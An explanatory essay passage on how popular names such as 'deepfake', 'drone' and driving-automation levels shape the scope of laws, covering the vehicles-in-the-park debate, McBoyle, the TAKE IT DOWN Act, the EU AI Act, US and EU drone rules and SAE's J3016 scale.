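# How popular names for technologies set the scope of the laws that regulate them: drone, driving-automation level, algorithm, deepfake, agent, frontier model

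## What it means for a word to set the scope of a law

The scope of a law is the set of things, acts and persons to which it applies. When legislators define the scope of a law on a new technology, they often start from the word the public already uses. Each of these words emphasises one feature. "Drone" suggests an aircraft with nobody on board, "driving-automation level" a number on a scale, "algorithm" a decision made by a computer, "deepfake" a convincing fake made by a machine, "agent" software that acts on its own, and "frontier model" an AI model more advanced than the rest. Drafters can make the feature by which people recognise a technology the legal test for who has to obey, even though that feature may not be what makes the technology harmful.

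### Three vocabularies in one law

A popular label is the name that the public, the press and politicians use for a technology. Engineers use their own terms, which usually refer to a method. A statutory definition sets what a word means within a particular law, and that meaning can differ from both popular and engineering usage.

All three vocabularies appear in the U.S. Congress' *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025), a federal law against publishing intimate images of people without their consent. "Deepfakes" is in the full title, as the D in the acronym. "Machine learning", the engineers' term for software that picks up patterns from data, is one of the techniques listed in the definition of "digital forgery". The offence itself uses that legal term, which hardly anyone uses in conversation, so a prosecutor never has to prove that an image is a deepfake. The U.S. Senate's *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2024),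 the bill as first introduced, made "deepfake" the defined term. The drafters later replaced the word in the body but kept it in the title.

How long a definition lasts depends on the kind of legal document it appears in. In the United States, changing the wording of a statute requires Congress to pass another statute. An agency writes rules under powers that a statute gives it, usually after publishing a draft for comment, and a court can strike down a rule that goes beyond those powers. An executive order is a president's instruction to federal agencies. It applies to private companies only as far as the Constitution or a statute allows, and the next president can revoke it. An agency can also enforce a statute as if it were one of the agency's own rules. For example, the TAKE IT DOWN Act requires many online platforms to remove an image within 48 hours of a valid request. Congress gave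 enforcement to the Federal Trade Commission, which treats a failure to comply as if the platform had broken one of its rules on unfair business practices.

### Vehicles in the park

In *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, H. L. A. Hart (1958) imagined a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a park, an example legal philosophers use to argue about how words set a law's scope. The rule clearly covers cars, but it is less clear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates, toy cars or airplanes. Hart called the settled cases the core of the word's meaning and the doubtful ones its penumbra. He argued that logic cannot settle a case in the penumbra because someone has to decide whether the word fits, and that a sound decision depends on some idea of what the law ought to be. New technologies often fall in the penumbra because, as he wrote, human invention keeps throwing up "variants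 on the familiar".

Lon Fuller (1958), in *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, challenged the idea of a core. He imagined local patriots who want to mount a Second World War truck, in perfect working order, on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. The truck is clearly a vehicle, but it is far from clear that the rule should exclude it. Fuller argued that easy cases are easy because everyone can see roughly what the rule is for. Nobody worries about the difference between a Ford and a Cadillac, because both must stay out whether the rule is meant to protect quiet or people out for a stroll.

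On Schauer's (2008) reading in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, Fuller would have largely accepted the penumbra, but he denied that language alone could ever fix a core. Hart's view implies that someone drafting a law should choose a word with a large core and few borderline cases, while Fuller's implies that no word is enough by itself and that the law should make its purpose clear.

Schauer also thinks that Hart almost certainly took the example from a real case, the U.S. Supreme Court's *McBoyle v. United States* (1931). A court had sentenced McBoyle to three years in prison for moving a stolen airplane from Illinois to Oklahoma, under a 1919 law against taking stolen motor vehicles across state lines. The law's definition of a motor vehicle listed cars, trucks and motorcycles, then added "any other self-propelled vehicle not designed for running on rails". An airplane seems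 to fit that wording, but the Supreme Court reversed the conviction. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes reasoned that in everyday speech "vehicle" calls up "the picture of a thing moving on land", and that a criminal law should give people fair warning in language they understand. He granted that Congress could give the word a broader meaning, as it had in a 1922 tariff law that counted aircraft as vehicles. A 1930 tariff law expressly excluded them.

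Tobia (2020), in *Testing Ordinary Meaning*, asked ordinary people, law students and judges what counts as a vehicle, and the three groups gave very similar answers. Most people in each group counted an airplane, and each group split over canoes. Tobia also tested two tools that courts use to find ordinary meaning, dictionaries and records of actual usage. People who worked from a dictionary definition tended to stretch the word, even to roller skates, while people who worked from usage records tended to limit it to cars and similar things. By Tobia's conservative estimate, relying on either tool gave the wrong answer in 20 to 35 percent of cases, and on the hardest items it misled at least 80 percent of users.

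Holmes may still have been right about 1931, since usage may have differed then and he was reading "vehicle" at the end of a list of road vehicles. But the evidence suggests that a word can have both a broad ordinary meaning, which for "vehicle" includes airplanes, canoes and even drones, and a narrow one built around the typical example, which Holmes chose. Courts may soon have a cheaper way to study ordinary meaning than surveying people. *The Ordinary Meaning Bot* (Kruse 2026) used the language model GPT-4o to simulate the 2,835 participants of the vehicle study and found no statistically significant difference from the human answers, though the published study may well have been in the model's training data.

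### Gaps and overreach

Fuller's second example is a law that makes it an offence to sleep in a railway station, evidently aimed at people who stretch out on benches while tired passengers stand. The police arrest two people under it. One is a passenger who nodded off sitting upright at three in the morning while waiting for a late train. The other had brought a blanket and pillow and settled in for the night, but the officer arrested him before he fell asleep. Only the passenger was asleep, so the law's wording covers him but not the man who had settled in for the night.

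These are the two ways in which scope can go wrong. Overinclusion, or overreach, is a case that falls inside the scope but does not cause the harm the law targets. Underinclusion, or a gap, is a case that causes the harm but falls outside. Take the park rule as a protection against collisions, and read "vehicle" as Holmes read it:

| | The rule covers it | The rule does not cover it |
|---|---|---|
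| **It causes the harm** | Correct: a car on the footpath; a man asleep across a station bench | Underinclusion: a drone flying at head height; the man with the pillow, still awake |
| **It does not cause the harm** | Overinclusion: the truck on its pedestal; the passenger who nodded off | Correct: a picnic blanket; a passenger who stays awake |

Filling in such a table requires first deciding what harm the law is meant to prevent. If the park rule is meant to keep the park quiet, a near-silent electric car moves from the top row to the bottom. Many disputes over whether a law "goes too far" are disagreements about its purpose.

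A rule that people can follow will also get some cases wrong. "Vehicle" is a proxy, an easily checked criterion that stands in for what the law is meant to address, here the danger to people on foot. A rule against "anything dangerous" would in theory have fewer gaps, but no visitor could tell in advance what to leave at the gate. Holmes accepted a gap for this reason. Although a stolen airplane does its owner the same wrong as a stolen car, he refused to extend the law merely because "a similar policy applies".

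### What a definition can test for

The European Union's AI Act uses several kinds of test at once. It sorts AI systems into four tiers by risk. The top tier is banned outright, and the European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists nine such practices, including social scoring and, since December 2026, "nudification" apps that generate intimate images of people without their consent. The second tier covers high-risk uses such as sorting job applicants' CVs or scoring credit, the third covers uses that mainly require disclosure, and the fourth covers everything else, which the Act does not regulate. General-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, have a separate chapter, which the Council and Parliament added to the Commission's original proposal. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service updated in October 2026, describes the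 Act as regulating systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities. The chapter on models has applied since August 2025. Under the European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation of 8 July, the high-risk rules will not apply until December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses and August 2028 for AI inside products that already have their own safety laws.

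A defining criterion is the feature that a definition tests for. The European Commission's *Article 3*, the Act's list of definitions, contains several kinds of criteria. The European Commission's *Article 51*, on the most capable models, adds one based on size. It uses training compute, the number of arithmetic operations performed to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP).

| Criterion | Example | Ease of enforcement |
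|---|---|---|
| Technique | "Machine learning" in the TAKE IT DOWN Act | Simple to write down; hard to prove from the finished product, and makers can switch methods |
| Physical feature | "Not designed for running on rails" in the 1919 theft law | An inspector can see it, and a designer can remove it |
| Function | An "emotion recognition system" in Article 3 | Survives a change of technique; awkward for products with many uses |
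| Degree of autonomy | "Varying levels of autonomy" in the definition of an AI system in Article 3 | Someone has to measure how much a person still does, and practice can differ from the manual |
| Intent | Publishing a minor's image in order to humiliate, in the TAKE IT DOWN Act | Spares the careless and the innocent; prosecutors must prove a state of mind |
| Harm | Psychological, financial or reputational harm, in the same Act | Closest to the law's aim; often provable only once the damage is done |
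| Size | More than 10^25 FLOP of training compute in Article 51 | A developer can estimate it in advance; the number ages as methods improve |
| Identity of the developer | The "provider" in Article 3, who markets a system under its own name | Easy to look up; companies can restructure, and a small firm can build a dangerous thing |

Most real definitions combine several of these criteria, and a criterion can appear in the text without narrowing the law's scope. The list of techniques in the TAKE IT DOWN Act ends with "any other computer-generated or technological means", so it excludes very little. The Act's main limit is the requirement that a reasonable person could not tell the image from an authentic one. In the EU's rule for large models, the compute threshold is a proxy. Passing 10^25 FLOP only creates a presumption that a model has "high-impact capabilities", and Article 51 also allows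 the European Commission to designate models on other grounds and requires it to update the threshold when necessary. The Commission describes the target as the most advanced models at a given time, a group that changes as new models appear.

### How a label gets into the scope

The simplest way is for the legislature to leave a word undefined, so that courts rely on its ordinary meaning or on how earlier cases interpreted it. Even laws full of definitions do this. The Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* notes that neither that Act nor the statute it amends defines "knowingly" or "publish". In *McBoyle*, a less obvious example, Congress had defined "motor vehicle", but the definition used the word "vehicle" without defining it, so the popular understanding of that word still affected the law's scope.

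Drafters may instead write a definition around the feature that the label suggests. "Drone" suggests an aircraft with no pilot on board, so the pilot's absence becomes the legal test. Similarly, the EU's definition of "deep fake" in Article 3 covers AI-made or AI-altered content that would falsely appear authentic or truthful, which roughly matches the two halves of the word.

A label can also influence which harms legislators choose to address. This influence is the hardest to demonstrate because we would need to know what they would have done if the word had not existed. The link between a law's label and its scope can also be loose. The title of the TAKE IT DOWN Act names only deepfakes, but the act also punishes the publication of authentic intimate images, with the same maximum prison terms. The popular word may have helped pass a bill that covers much more than deepfakes. Likewise,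 a gap in a law that uses a popular label does not prove that the label caused the gap.

Drafters often borrow definitions because one that courts already know is safer than a new one. But a borrowed definition comes from a law with a different purpose. Holmes noticed that the wording of the 1919 theft law followed state motor-vehicle statutes and the traffic regulations of the District of Columbia, none of which anyone could suppose "to leave the earth". A theft law needs to mention airplanes even though a traffic code doesn't, and the drafters seem to have copied the omission. The TAKE IT DOWN Act takes "intimate visual depiction" from a 2022 law that, as the Congressional Research Service explains, gives victims a right to sue, so a phrase from civil lawsuits now helps determine who commits a crime. The EU's AI Act takes "personal data" and "profiling" from the Union's data protection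 regulation.

Finally, a company may be able to choose whether a rule covers its product by choosing how to label it. Article 3 defines the "intended purpose" of an AI system as the use that the provider specifies in its instructions, sales materials and technical documents. It also defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse", to account for customers who ignore the instructions, but much still depends on the provider's own description. Two firms could sell much the same software, one as a tool for ranking job applicants and the other as a general document sorter. The first firm's product would fall in the high-risk tier, while the second firm could at least argue that its product does not.

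## "Drone": from military aircraft to aviation and privacy law

People use the word "drone" both for toys that fit in one hand and for military aircraft with a wider wingspan than many airliners. American aviation law mostly says "unmanned aircraft", while many American privacy laws define the term "drone". Both kinds of law depend on whether there is a pilot on board. This criterion is sensible for preventing collisions, because a pilot on the ground cannot look out of a cockpit window for other aircraft. It makes less sense for preventing spying, because a camera takes the same picture whether or not a pilot is on board.

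### From gunnery target to toy

The usual account of the word starts in 1935 with the Queen Bee, a radio-controlled British biplane used for target practice. Delmer Fahrney, the officer who ran the US Navy's programme to develop something similar, adopted the name "drone", probably as a nod to the British name. In 2001 the United States began firing missiles at people from the Predator, an aircraft whose crew sat on the ground, and "drone" came to suggest remote killing. In 2010 the French company Parrot named a toy quadcopter, a small helicopter with four rotors that people steered with a phone, the AR.Drone.

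Many people who worked with these aircraft disliked the word "drone." The editor of Aerospace America, an engineering magazine, recalled in a column that builders thought it suggested a crude machine droning overhead, while soldiers objected to the implication that nobody was in control. The magazine accepted the word only after hobbyists had made it ordinary and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US air safety regulator, had set up a Drone Advisory Committee. Several states wrote their first drone privacy laws in 2013, during this change, when the word could mean either a missile-carrying aircraft or a toy. Researchers have since run survey experiments on whether the word itself affects opinion.

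### What the official terms test for

*Unmanned, Remotely Piloted, or Something Else* (Huttunen, 2017) compares the terms that regulators use. The main ones come from US law and the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations body for air travel.

| Term | Source | What makes an aircraft fit |
|---|---|---|
| Unmanned aircraft | US law | Someone operates it "without the possibility of direct human intervention from within or on the aircraft" |
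| Unmanned aircraft | ICAO | Its makers or users intend it "to operate with no pilot on board" |
| Remotely piloted aircraft | ICAO | It is unmanned, and someone flies it "from a remote pilot station" |
| Autonomous aircraft | ICAO | It is unmanned and does "not allow pilot intervention in the management of the flight" |
| Model aircraft | US law, 2012 to 2018 | It is unmanned and capable of sustained flight, and its operator keeps it in sight and flies it "for hobby or recreational purposes" |

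The two definitions of "unmanned aircraft" usually cover the same aircraft, but they could classify a pilotless air taxi differently if a passenger can press a button to make it land. ICAO's definition would still apply because the passenger is not a pilot, but the American one might not, because the button arguably allows human intervention from within the aircraft.

Even "pilot" is ambiguous. The Chicago Convention of 1944, the main treaty on international civil aviation, has a special rule for aircraft "capable of being flown without a pilot". ICAO maintains that only a person on board counts as a pilot, which would make the rule cover every unmanned aircraft. If a person steering from the ground also counts, the rule covers only aircraft that nobody can steer after launch. Huttunen thinks ICAO's reading is practical but that ordinary usage favours the second, since somebody who flies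 an aircraft by radio is piloting it. ICAO appeals to the drafters' intent, but the drafters seem to have copied the phrase from a 1929 protocol without much thought.

ICAO's distinction between remotely piloted and autonomous aircraft also leaves many drones without a clear category. These drones follow a programmed route while a person watches, ready to take over. It is doubtful that anyone is piloting them, since nobody is steering, but they are not autonomous either, because a pilot can intervene. Brookings' *What is a Drone, Anyway* (2012) raised the same difficulty about the popular word, which strictly speaking meant an aircraft that flies itself. Under that meaning, it is unclear whether an aircraft becomes a drone for the few minutes that its remote pilot switches on the autopilot. A definition based only on the pilot's location avoids this question, because nobody has to measure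 how much of the flying the person does.

### One foam plane, in and out of the law

In October 2011 Raphael Pirker flew a foam model plane with a camera over the University of Virginia for a client who wanted promotional footage. The FAA sought a $10,000 penalty for careless or reckless flying. It alleged that the plane had flown as low as ten feet and as high as 1,500, and that one person had to get out of its way.

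Pirker's main defence was that the rule against reckless operation covered "aircraft", and a model was not one. In March 2014 Patrick Geraghty, an administrative law judge at the National Transportation Safety Board, which hears appeals against FAA penalties, agreed and dismissed the case. The FAA had long handled model planes through voluntary safety advice, and Geraghty found no binding rule that applied to Pirker's. If every device that flies were an aircraft, he added, the FAA could make the "risible argument" that its rules applied to someone throwing a paper plane or a toy balsa glider.

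The full Board reversed the ruling that November. FAA regulations define an aircraft as a device used or intended for flight in the air, and the Board found no exception for small devices or for those without a pilot on board. It sent the case back for a decision on whether the flight had been reckless. Pirker settled for $1,100 in January 2015 without admitting fault.

The breadth was deliberate. Snead and Seibler (2017), in *Redefining “Aircraft,” Defining “Drone”*, trace the statutory definition to a 1926 act that covered any contrivance for flight "now known or hereafter invented", which may have been a way to avoid writing a new statute for each new machine. Writing for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, they list what happens when laws for crewed planes apply to toys:

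- Pointing a laser at an aircraft is a federal crime with up to five years in prison, because the beam can blind a pilot. A half-pound drone has no pilot to blind.
- Someone who crashes a drone in the back garden and picks up the pieces without telling anyone could, on a literal reading, be tampering with the wreckage of a civil aircraft, with a maximum sentence of ten years.
- An aircraft must display its registration papers at the entrance to the cabin or cockpit.

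These are clear cases of overinclusion on paper, but advocates compiled the list by reading each law as literally as possible, and it does not show that prosecutors read the laws that way. The FAA had also issued separate rules for small commercial drones, known as Part 107, in 2016. Snead and Seibler date the FAA's claim that drones are aircraft to 2015, although the Board had already accepted that claim in Pirker's case.

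They also rely on *McBoyle*, the stolen-airplane case, and argue that the word "aircraft" does not make people think of a quadcopter. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because the 1926 act, unlike the 1919 theft law, expressly covered future inventions. Regulators can also easily exclude paper planes. Guidance from Britain's aviation regulator, the CAA's *What is and isn't an unmanned aircraft*, lists paper aeroplanes, frisbees and the simplest hand-launched gliders as things that are not unmanned aircraft.

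Congress had meanwhile protected hobbyists under a different name. Section 336 of a 2012 act provided that the FAA "may not promulgate any rule or regulation regarding a model aircraft". To qualify, an operator had to fly purely for recreation, follow the safety guidelines of a national hobby organisation and give way to crewed aircraft. The plane could weigh no more than 55 pounds unless such an organisation had certified it. Pirker's plane would have failed to qualify only because a client was paying for the flight. The same plane on the same route could count as a model or as an ordinary unmanned aircraft depending on the purpose of the flight, even though the danger to people was the same.

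In December 2015 the FAA nevertheless required hobbyists to register aircraft weighing more than 0.55 pounds (250 grams). It argued that this was not a new rule, because models had always been aircraft that the law required owners to register, and the FAA had merely stopped making an exception for them. John Taylor, a hobbyist, sued. One of his arguments, which Snead and Seibler quote, was that an aircraft is a tool a person uses to fly, so a machine flying by itself is not one.

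In *Taylor v. Huerta*, decided in May 2017, the federal appeals court in Washington struck down the registration requirement for hobbyists. Judge Brett Kavanaugh wrote that Congress had banned rules about model aircraft, that the requirement was such a rule, and that "statutory interpretation does not get much simpler". Hobbyists could again fly without registering until that December, when Congress restored registration in a defence bill. In October 2018 Congress repealed section 336, which contained the ban, and replaced it with an exception for "limited recreational operations of unmanned aircraft" that requires registration, a safety test and compliance with height limits.

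Over seven years, the law changed on whether the same kind of foam plane was an aircraft and whether new rules could apply to it, though the plane itself had not changed. The word "model" moved the plane out of scope, and "drone" had little to do with it. "Model" suggests a harmless hobby, and Congress turned that suggestion into a test of the flyer's purpose. The test had some basis, since hobby clubs had their own safety rules, but it made less sense once anyone could buy a quadcopter in a shop and fly it an hour later.

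### Sorting by risk

Huttunen reports that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency wanted to drop the "model aircraft" category because operators could escape the rules by calling their aircraft models, and because non-commercial flights caused a significant number of incidents. It is often hard to tell which aerial photography flights are recreational.

The EU's Regulation 2019/947, which has applied since the end of 2020, covers unmanned aircraft whether or not anybody is paying and sorts their flights into three categories:

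| Category | Typical flight | What the operator needs |
|---|---|---|
| Open | Under 25 kilograms, within sight, below 120 metres, never over a crowd | No prior permission, but limits that depend on weight and distance from people |
| Specific | A flight that breaks one of those limits, such as a long pipeline inspection | Usually an authorisation that rests on a risk assessment |
| Certified | Carrying passengers, or flying a large aircraft over a crowd | Certification much like that for crewed aviation |

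Under these rules, Pirker's flight would have fallen outside the open category because of its height, and his fee would have made no difference. Weight, height and distance from people are still proxies, but they are directly related to how likely a crash is to hurt someone. The regulation also includes a privacy criterion. An operator in the open category must register a drone that weighs 250 grams or more, or a lighter one that has a camera or another sensor that can capture personal data, unless the lighter drone is legally a toy.

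The EU kept some special treatment for hobbyists by letting national authorities give model-flying clubs more generous terms. Huttunen foresaw that people could get around the stricter rules by founding a club.

### The police drone and the police helicopter

Privacy law in the United States took a different course, because courts had already decided that police could look down from aircraft. In *Florida v. Riley* (1989), a sheriff's deputy could not see into Michael Riley's greenhouse from the road, so he circled above it in a helicopter at 400 feet and saw marijuana through a gap in the roof. The Supreme Court held that this was not a search under the Constitution, so the deputy had not needed a warrant. Four justices reached that conclusion largely because the helicopter could lawfully fly at that height. Sandra Day O'Connor, who cast the fifth vote, asked instead whether members of the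 public flew at that height often enough that Riley could not reasonably expect privacy from above.

In 2013 Florida's legislature passed the Freedom from Unwarranted Surveillance Act, which forbids police to gather evidence with a "drone" unless they have a warrant, face an emergency such as a danger to life, or are countering a terrorist threat that the Secretary of Homeland Security has identified. Courts may not admit evidence that police collect in breach of the Act. The Act does not restrict helicopters, so a deputy could repeat the flight over Riley's greenhouse without a warrant, but would need one to fly a quadcopter with the same camera at the same 400 feet. More than a dozen other states have comparable laws.

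The best defence of this difference is that helicopters are expensive. A police force has to pay for the machine, fuel and crew, so it reserves flights for cases that seem worth the money, and people below can usually hear the helicopter. The same force can buy a quadcopter for the price of a laptop and fly it over anyone. In *United States v. Jones* (2012), a case about a GPS tracker on a car, Justice Samuel Alito wrote that the greatest protections of privacy had once been "neither constitutional nor statutory, but practical". On this view, a drone law replaces a practical protection that cheap aircraft removed.

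O'Connor's reasoning supplies another defence. If privacy from above depends on how often the public flies at a given height, then people's claim to it weakens as more hobbyists fly quadcopters. Florida's legislature dealt with this in 2015. It extended the Act to private drone users and presumed that people have a reasonable expectation of privacy on their own property if nobody at ground level can see them, even if a drone could.

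But surveillance from crewed planes can also be extremely cheap per resident observed. In 2020 the Baltimore police hired a company to fly small crewed planes over the city for up to 12 hours a day, with cameras that photographed about 90 percent of the city every second. Each person appeared as a speck, but analysts could track a speck to and from a crime scene and link it to footage from street cameras. In *Leaders of a Beautiful Struggle v. Baltimore Police Department* (2021), a federal appeals court ruled by eight votes to seven that using the data without a warrant was an unconstitutional search, because it exposed the whole pattern of people's movements. A law like Florida's would not have stopped the programme, because every plane had a pilot.

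In *State v. McKelvey* (2024), state troopers in a crewed plane had used a zoom lens to photograph a greenhouse beside a man's home. The Alaska Supreme Court held that the state's constitution requires police to get a warrant before using an aircraft and magnifying equipment to study the private area around a house. Alaska's legislature had restricted police drones in 2014, but that law did not cover the troopers' plane. The court's rule applies to both crewed aircraft and drones.

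The Baltimore court objected to how long and how widely the police watched, and the Alaska court objected to how closely they looked. Police can do all of this from piloted aircraft too. A drone statute covers the aircraft that police can most easily use in large numbers, which is a good reason to have one, but it leaves surveillance from other aircraft to the courts. Such a statute can also block uses that few people object to. Florida has since added exceptions for viewing crowds of 50 or more and for collecting evidence at traffic crashes.

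### A definition from the Pentagon

Some of these laws took their definition from the military. *1.30.010 Definitions*, in the code of Pierce County, Washington, defines a drone as a powered aerial vehicle that has no human operator aboard, gets its lift from aerodynamic forces, and can fly autonomously or by remote control. It also "can be expendable or recoverable and can carry a lethal or nonlethal payload", although county governments do not usually need to decide whether an aircraft is expendable.

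For years, the US Department of Defense's dictionary of military terms defined an "unmanned aerial vehicle" in almost exactly these words, so it is very probably the original source. The wording was useful to the department, whose dictionary went on to exclude cruise missiles and artillery shells, which also fly without a pilot and carry lethal payloads. Pierce County instead excluded satellites, which do not use aerodynamic lift and so could never have met the definition.

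The county may have copied a state's definition rather than the Pentagon's. Florida's 2013 Act lists the same five features by number, ending with the lethal or nonlethal payload, and Tennessee passed an act of the same name that year with much the same definition. Wisconsin's law keeps the aerodynamic lift and the phrase "expendable or recoverable", but replaces the payload, the element most relevant to privacy, with a requirement for a device that gathers, records or transmits sounds or images.

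The striking words about lethal payloads do little legal work. A camera is a nonlethal payload, and almost any drone can carry one. "Powered" and "aerodynamic" sound like neutral engineering, but they are what creates a gap, as a few hard cases show:

| | "Unmanned aircraft" in US aviation law | "Remotely piloted aircraft" (ICAO) | "Drone" in Florida and Pierce County |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tethered balloon with a camera | Fits the wording, though the FAA has separate rules for moored balloons | Outside: nobody is piloting it | Outside: it has no engine and floats instead of using aerodynamic lift |
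| Crewed plane with a long lens | Outside | Outside | Outside |
| Toy quadcopter as light as a few sheets of paper | Covered, though a hobbyist need not register it | Covered if somebody steers it | Covered if it can lift any payload at all |
| Ground robot with a camera | Outside | Outside | Outside |

Police can watch a neighbourhood for days with a camera hung from a tethered balloon, more cheaply than with a quadcopter whose battery lasts half an hour. Because of how Florida's drone statute defines a drone, it does not require them to get a warrant for this. Pierce County also has a separate definition of "unmanned aircraft", which matches the federal one, so the balloon appears to fit only one of the county's two terms.

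### What the newest US rules count as a drone

Two federal agencies have been writing drone rules since 2025, and both start from the absence of a pilot on board. The FAA's proposal for long-range flights, Part 108, would let drones routinely fly out of their operators' sight. CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight* explains that most commercial operators need an individual waiver for such flights under Part 107. On 3 December, four days before Congress's deadline, Ryan (2026) reported in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* that the final version was still under White House review.

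The proposal covers much larger machines than the word "drone" usually suggests. AirData's *Part 108*, a guide from a drone software company, gives a weight limit of 1,320 pounds, compared with 55 pounds under Part 107. DLA Piper's *FAA proposes comprehensive BVLOS UAS regulatory framework* (2025) notes that the rule is for low-altitude flights and does not allow passengers, so a pilotless air taxi could not operate under Part 108 even though it would be an unmanned aircraft. The proposal would not require anyone to hold a pilot's licence. DroneXL's *New FAA Drone Rules Part 108 Explained* (2025) quotes the FAA's reasoning that a licence does not suit aircraft that increasingly fly themselves.

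Part 108 would also change who gives way. A small drone under Part 107 must yield to every other aircraft. Under the proposal, Ryan explains, a crewed plane that does not broadcast its position electronically would in some circumstances have to yield to a drone, except in places such as airport approaches. The right of way would depend partly on whether others can detect an aircraft, which is more relevant to collisions than whether anyone is on board. A plane without a transmitter may still be hard for a drone to avoid. In January 2026 the FAA reopened public comment on this part of the proposal.

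The second agency is the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which must approve most electronic devices before anyone can import or sell them. It keeps a list of equipment it is barred from approving because national security agencies consider the equipment too risky. *The FCC Covered List* (Badgi, 2026) describes how the list has grown from particular suppliers to whole categories of foreign technology. In December 2025 the FCC added every foreign-made drone, along with critical components such as motors and flight controllers. The FCC's *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Announces Addition of Uncrewed Aircraft Systems* (2025) cites the risks of surveillance, data theft, attacks, and dependence on foreign factories. The ban applies to new models, so shops can keep selling models that are already approved.

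The FCC took its definition of a drone from its own radio rules, which repeat the aviation wording about human intervention "from within or on the aircraft". A phrase from air safety law thus set the scope of an import ban aimed mainly at spying and supply-chain risks, and that scope soon proved too narrow in some cases and too broad in others.

The overreach was in covering toys. A palm-sized quadcopter with no camera or internet connection cannot steal much data, but it was covered because it flies without a pilot. In June 2026 the FCC exempted toy drones that meet twelve conditions (FCC, 2026). These include weighing no more than 150 grams, flying for no more than ten minutes, and having no camera, microphone or satellite navigation. The seller must also explicitly market them as toys. Most of the conditions concern what the machine can do, but the marketing condition brings back some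 of the old "model aircraft" problem, because the seller chooses how to market the drone.

In January the FCC (2026) confirmed that the list did not cover "non-aerial drones", because its definition required an aircraft. This left a gap, since a wheeled or four-legged robot can carry the same cameras and send the same data abroad. In July the FCC (2026) closed much of this gap with a separate category, "advanced robotic devices". Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs*, a law firm's summary, describes these as mobile, networked robots of more than 4.4 pounds with sensors and some ability to navigate on their own. The category therefore excludes a one-pound robot with a camera, although a one-pound drone with the same camera is covered. Steptoe's *FCC Adds Drones to the Covered List* points out that only the drone category explicitly includes components. The list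 covers a foreign camera designed mainly for drones, but not an ordinary one that somebody could strap to a drone.

Also in July, the FCC (2026) proposed to stop imports and sales of "military-grade" foreign drones, even models it had already approved. The term suggests weapons, and the proposal does cover drones designed to incorporate military equipment, but it also covers any drone that weighs 55 pounds or more, has a thermal camera or laser scanner, or can spray pesticide. The FCC fears someone could use spraying drones to spread chemical or biological agents. The proposal would also cover drones for light shows, because the ability to fly in formation could help a swarm overwhelm air defences.

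## Levels of driving automation: when the maker's own classification decides which rules apply

Classifying the person in the driver's seat of a modern car is harder than seeing whether an aircraft has a pilot on board, because that person may be driving, supervising software that drives, or sitting idle. American regulators therefore use an engineering scale that runs from level 0 to level 5. In California, a company needs a special state permit to test a level 3 car on public roads, while a level 2 car is legally an ordinary car. The level depends on what the maker designed the software to do, so makers have a large say in which rules apply to them.

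### Who does what at each level

SAE International, a professional association of engineers, first published the scale in 2014 under the number J3016. The 2021 edition, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems*, divides the work of driving between a person and a system. That work, the "dynamic driving task", includes steering, controlling speed, watching for hazards, reacting to them and signalling, but not choosing a destination. Automatic emergency braking does not count as driving automation because it acts only briefly and leaves the driver's job unchanged.

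A feature that continuously handles either steering or speed is level 1, and one that handles both is level 2, as long as a person still has to watch the road. If the system also does all the watching and reacting, it is at least level 3.

Levels 3 and 4 differ in who takes over when a part fails or the car reaches the limit of the conditions it can handle. At level 3 a person must be ready to take over, and the system has to keep driving for at least several seconds after it signals the person to do so. At level 4 the system can bring the car to a safe stop without help. The conditions a system can handle, such as types of road, weather and speed, are its "operational design domain". Only level 5 has no such limits, except those that would also stop a competent human driver.

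| Level | Steering and speed | Watching the road | Taking over after a failure | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Person | Person | Person | A car with emergency braking only |
| 1 | Shared | Person | Person | Cruise control that keeps its distance from the car ahead |
| 2 | System | Person | Person | The same, with steering that keeps the car in its lane |
| 3 | System | System | Person | A feature that drives in motorway traffic jams |
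| 4 | System | System | System | A taxi with no driver that stays within one city |
| 5 | System | System | System | A car that can drive anywhere a person can |

SAE warns against reading the level numbers as a ranking. Shuttles that run on enclosed tracks at airports have been at level 4 for decades, and they are much easier to build than a level 3 car that can drive in rain and mixed traffic. Levels also apply to individual features, so the same car could have a level 2 feature for motorways and a level 4 feature that parks it.

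SAE states that levels are "assigned, rather than measured". A feature's level reflects what the maker intends the person and the system to do, so no set of tests can conclusively establish it. Poor performance does not change the level. Someone who falls asleep while using a level 3 feature is still, under the scale, the person who is ready to take over. Two cars could therefore behave identically on the same street and have different levels, because one maker expects the driver to watch the road and the other does not.

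Classifying a system by its designer's intent is reasonable for engineers, who need to know what the designer was counting on the driver to do. When a law uses the same classification, a test that appears to measure the degree of autonomy largely measures intent, and the company that has to obey the law knows that intent best.

### From engineers' vocabulary to legal boundary

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator of vehicle safety, published its own five-level scale, numbered 0 to 4, in May 2013. Its top level roughly covered SAE's levels 4 and 5. In September 2016 NHTSA adopted SAE's scale to end the confusion of having two.

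California's 2012 law on autonomous vehicles, passed before SAE's scale existed, defined autonomous technology as technology that can drive a vehicle without a person actively controlling or monitoring it. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) later added SAE's levels. Its *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) counted a test vehicle as autonomous if its technology made it capable of operating at level 3, 4 or 5, as defined in the September 2016 edition of J3016. Naming a particular edition prevents a private committee from changing the scope of California law by revising its own document.

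SAE describes its levels as "technical rather than legal", but it also lists answering "questions of scope" in laws and regulations among their purposes. It rejects the popular words that lawmakers had been using. It avoids "autonomous" because even the most advanced system follows its users' commands, and "self-driving" because people use it for anything from a car with nobody in it to a car that only helps with steering. It also avoids "unmanned", the word in aviation law, because an empty car might have a remote driver. California kept "autonomous vehicle" as its legal term and used SAE's levels to define it.

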